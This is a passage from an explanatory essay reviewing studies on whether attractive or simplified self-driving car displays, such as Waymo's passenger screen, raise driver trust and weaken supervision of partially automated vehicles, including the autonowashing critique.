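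The instructions may have encouraged this effect, because the researchers repeatedly asked students to rate the car and tablet as a single system. Even so, students' ratings of beauty did not correlate significantly with trust. Trust correlated much more strongly, at 0.68, with their ratings of how practical the system was.

Frison also measured braking and concluded that students drove more carefully when the tablet was worse. In the unreliable group, with the easy-to-use tablet, the median brake press lasted 1.99 seconds with the attractive design and 2.42 seconds with the ugly one. But students pressed the brake a median of seven times with the attractive design and six with the ugly one, so multiplying the medians gives a rough total of 14 seconds of braking for both. With the hard-to-use tablet, the presses were slightly longer with the attractive design, contrary to the hypothesis,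 but the difference was not significant.

None of these measures shows how soon students reacted when the car missed a vehicle. A driver who brakes late may press the pedal for longer because the vehicle ahead is already close.

### 3D displays, attractive navigation and realistic terrain

*Effects of 3D Displays on Mental Workload, Situation Awareness, Trust, and Performance* (Colley, Stampf and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a "shiny" display could create a halo effect in a self-driving car. Fifteen people watched three simulated rides on a large television as passengers. A smaller screen in front of them showed the road, other road users and everyone's predicted paths. The same content appeared once on a flat display and once on each of two 3D displays.

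Only the ratings of how well the car recognized other vehicles differed significantly. The researchers also found moderate evidence that the type of display did not affect trust. By convention, "moderate" means the data were 3 to 10 times as likely with no effect as with one. But depth is only one aspect of visual quality, and 15 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

An impressive display can even help drivers. Colley and colleagues cite work by Weidner and Broll in which 3D dashboards helped people assess the situation and perform better in partially automated cars, where they sometimes had to take over.

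An attractive design may not stop errors from lowering people's trust in a system. Weinstock, Oron-Gilad and Parmet (2012), in *The effect of system aesthetics on trust, cooperation, satisfaction and annoyance*, gave people an attractive or plain in-car navigation system that was either 100% or 85% accurate. Errors lowered trust and satisfaction with both designs. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can often tell when navigation has gone wrong, whereas a driver supervising automation may never notice that a cyclist is missing from the screen.

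Research on software agents gives more reason for concern. *Brains or Beauty* (Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski) found that an agent's attractiveness affected people's ratings of trust and accuracy as much as its reliability did, and possibly more. But an unreliable agent doesn't put its user in physical danger, and Frison's students cared much more about the car's failures than about the look of its tablet.

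The evidence on realistic pictures comes from a military task. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched terrain for camouflaged targets. Cues pointed to some of the targets and were either always right or right 75% of the time. More realistic terrain made people rely more on the cues when they were reliable. Lee and See cite similar research as evidence that realistic images increase trust.

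A closely related dissertation, Yeh's *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), suggests another explanation. It found that realism did not directly influence trust, and attributed realism's effects to the targets being harder to see. People who can't find a target themselves have more reason to follow a cue, whatever they think of the picture. Drivers can usually see the street directly, so they have less reason to rely on the display for this. But realistic detail could make a small cyclist on the screen harder to find, as it did with the targets.

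### What happens when the picture is steadier or fuller?

In *Entwicklung und Validierung eines Anzeigekonzeptes für den Erstkontakt mit vollautomatisiertem Fahren* ("Development and validation of a display concept for first contact with fully automated driving"), Gauer (2022) studied passengers on real roads while a hidden person drove. Passengers' trust generally rose during their first experience of the car, but errors on the display could stop it from rising further. Gauer concludes that displays need to tolerate faults.

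That advice makes sense for a passenger whose car is driving well. But a supervising driver may be right to stop gaining trust in the car if the errors come from the software that controls it. A display that hides those errors could then lead drivers to trust the car more than they should. Gauer's experiments can't show this, because the hidden driver didn't depend on the display.

A fuller display can improve driving if it adds the right information. *Design of head-up display interfaces for automated vehicles* tested four head-up displays with 30 people in a simulated semi-automated car. The displays differed in how much they showed, how often they showed it and how wide an area they covered. Drivers performed better when the display gave them information that supported situation awareness, but its width made no overall difference. These results don't support adding trees and buildings,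 which make the picture look more complete without helping the driver find a hazard.

### Why designers clean up the picture

Designers can reasonably argue that a jittery picture also misleads drivers. Suppose a driver sees 14 flickers an hour that have nothing to do with danger and brakes for one in ten of them. They would then brake needlessly about once every 43 minutes, possibly with another vehicle close behind. Removing those flickers would make the drive safer, provided the display still warned of real problems.

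A picture can also be cleaner without being more realistic. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, removed detail from its passenger screen. In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, Ryan Powell, who led user-experience design at Waymo, explains that the company first drew nearby vehicles using laser points from the car's lidar. The points covered only the sides facing the sensor, so the vehicles looked half-finished, "almost like an error". The designers worried that this would make riders doubt the technology, so they replaced the points with flat blue rectangles.

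The rectangles may be more faithful than the points. The points show what the sensor measured, but software that has recognized a car should represent all of it, including the far side. If the planner works with the whole car, the points could have led a rider to conclude wrongly that the software had missed half of it, and the polished picture removed that false warning.

Waymo still drew pedestrians and cyclists from laser points because riders liked seeing the figures' arms and legs move. Powell says riders consider people the most important thing for the car to notice.

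The designers also dimmed buildings so they wouldn't draw attention away from road users, and rejected more saturated colors because they made the screen feel too intrusive. These choices should make the picture easier to read at a glance, which would matter even more to a driver than to a passenger.

### Reassuring passengers and reassuring drivers

Waymo designed its screen to increase trust. Claims Journal (2017) describes an early mockup that lit up the cars relevant to the situation to make passengers confident that the system was competent. In a later talk, published as IIT Institute of Design's *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo*, Powell said all of the company's design work had started with the question of whether people would get into a self-driving car.

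Waymo (2019) encouraged riders to catch up on email or listen to music, and used sound when it needed their attention. The screen then always showed a simplified view of what the sensors detected, with messages such as "yielding to pedestrians". Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced a Calm Mode for its new vehicle that dims the screen and shows very little trip information. Waymo can offer this because its passengers don't have to catch the car's mistakes.

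The same increase in trust is riskier for a supervising driver than for a robotaxi passenger. To use invented numbers, suppose a partially automated car makes 100 dangerous mistakes over some distance and its driver catches 95. If a reassuring display makes the driver slightly less attentive, so that they catch only 90, the uncaught mistakes double from 5 to 10. A robotaxi passenger catches none of the car's mistakes whatever the display shows, so the change in trust doesn't affect the number of crashes on that ride.

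Passengers can still trust a robotaxi too much when they decide whether to get in. An attractive screen could persuade someone to choose a service that is less safe than they think. To prevent that, passengers need reliable information about the service's safety record, which a picture of nearby pedestrians can't provide.

### The autonowashing argument

Critics see polished displays as part of a wider tendency to oversell automation. In *Autonowashing* (2020), Liza Dixon, who studies driver assistance and trust, named this tendency after greenwashing, which means exaggerating how environmentally friendly a product is. Dixon's definition, quoted in Gizmodo, covers exaggerating both what a system can do and how little supervision it needs. Dixon argues that media and marketing descriptions shape what people think a car can do, and later how they use it.

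This argument applies to a scene rendering if the picture encourages the same mistaken belief. Drivers see the rendering on every trip, whereas they may see an advertisement only a few times. The concern is greatest when a carmaker takes an interface from a car that doesn't need supervision and uses it in one that does, as Tesla did with its quiet mode. A driver who has ridden in a robotaxi might reasonably associate a calm, nearly empty screen with having nothing to do.

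It is harder to show that the rendering itself causes overtrust. Owners of cars with polished displays have also heard the system's name, seen the advertising and taken many trips without a problem. Any of these could raise trust, and owners with plain displays may have had the same experiences.

Overselling also doesn't explain every failure to supervise the car. The Next Web's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in ‘self-driving’ cars* (2020) blames deaths on companies that oversell the technology and drivers who trust it too much. But the driver in the San Antonio crash apparently understood the system's limits and still looked away from the road. A plainer rendering or more honest advertising might not have changed that.

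### Do trust ratings predict what drivers do?

The evidence shows that an interface's appearance can slightly change how people feel about a car, but it doesn't show that a polished rendering makes drivers who are supervising the car react later. Researchers who rely on trust ratings have to assume that more trust means worse supervision, and two experiments on uncertainty displays suggest this isn't always true.

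Drivers took over earlier when the display showed that the automation was unsure, both with the humanlike symbol that Beller and others tested and with the bars that Helldin and others used. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* points out that trust rose with the symbol and fell with the bars. The trust ratings alone would have suggested opposite effects on supervision, but both displays improved it. A designer who removes signs of uncertainty to keep the screen clean could lose that benefit.

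These results are a stronger argument against hiding uncertainty than Frison's ratings are against attractive design. They also suggest that a display can be both attractive and informative. Frison notes that carmakers could, in theory, reduce overtrust by making their interfaces ugly and hard to use. Frison instead recommends showing the system's decisions and uncertainty, and preventing drivers from using the system where it isn't designed to work.

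Researchers would need a large experiment to find out whether visual quality alone affects braking. The difference in distrust between Frison's attractive and ugly designs was about 0.22 standard deviations. If a more attractive rendering delayed braking by a similarly small amount, and each driver saw only one version, the experiment would need about 325 drivers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Simulator studies of displays for drivers who supervise the automation have typically had 18 to 52 participants in total. Showing every driver both versions would require far fewer people, but a driver who had already experienced one failure would probably be watching for the next.
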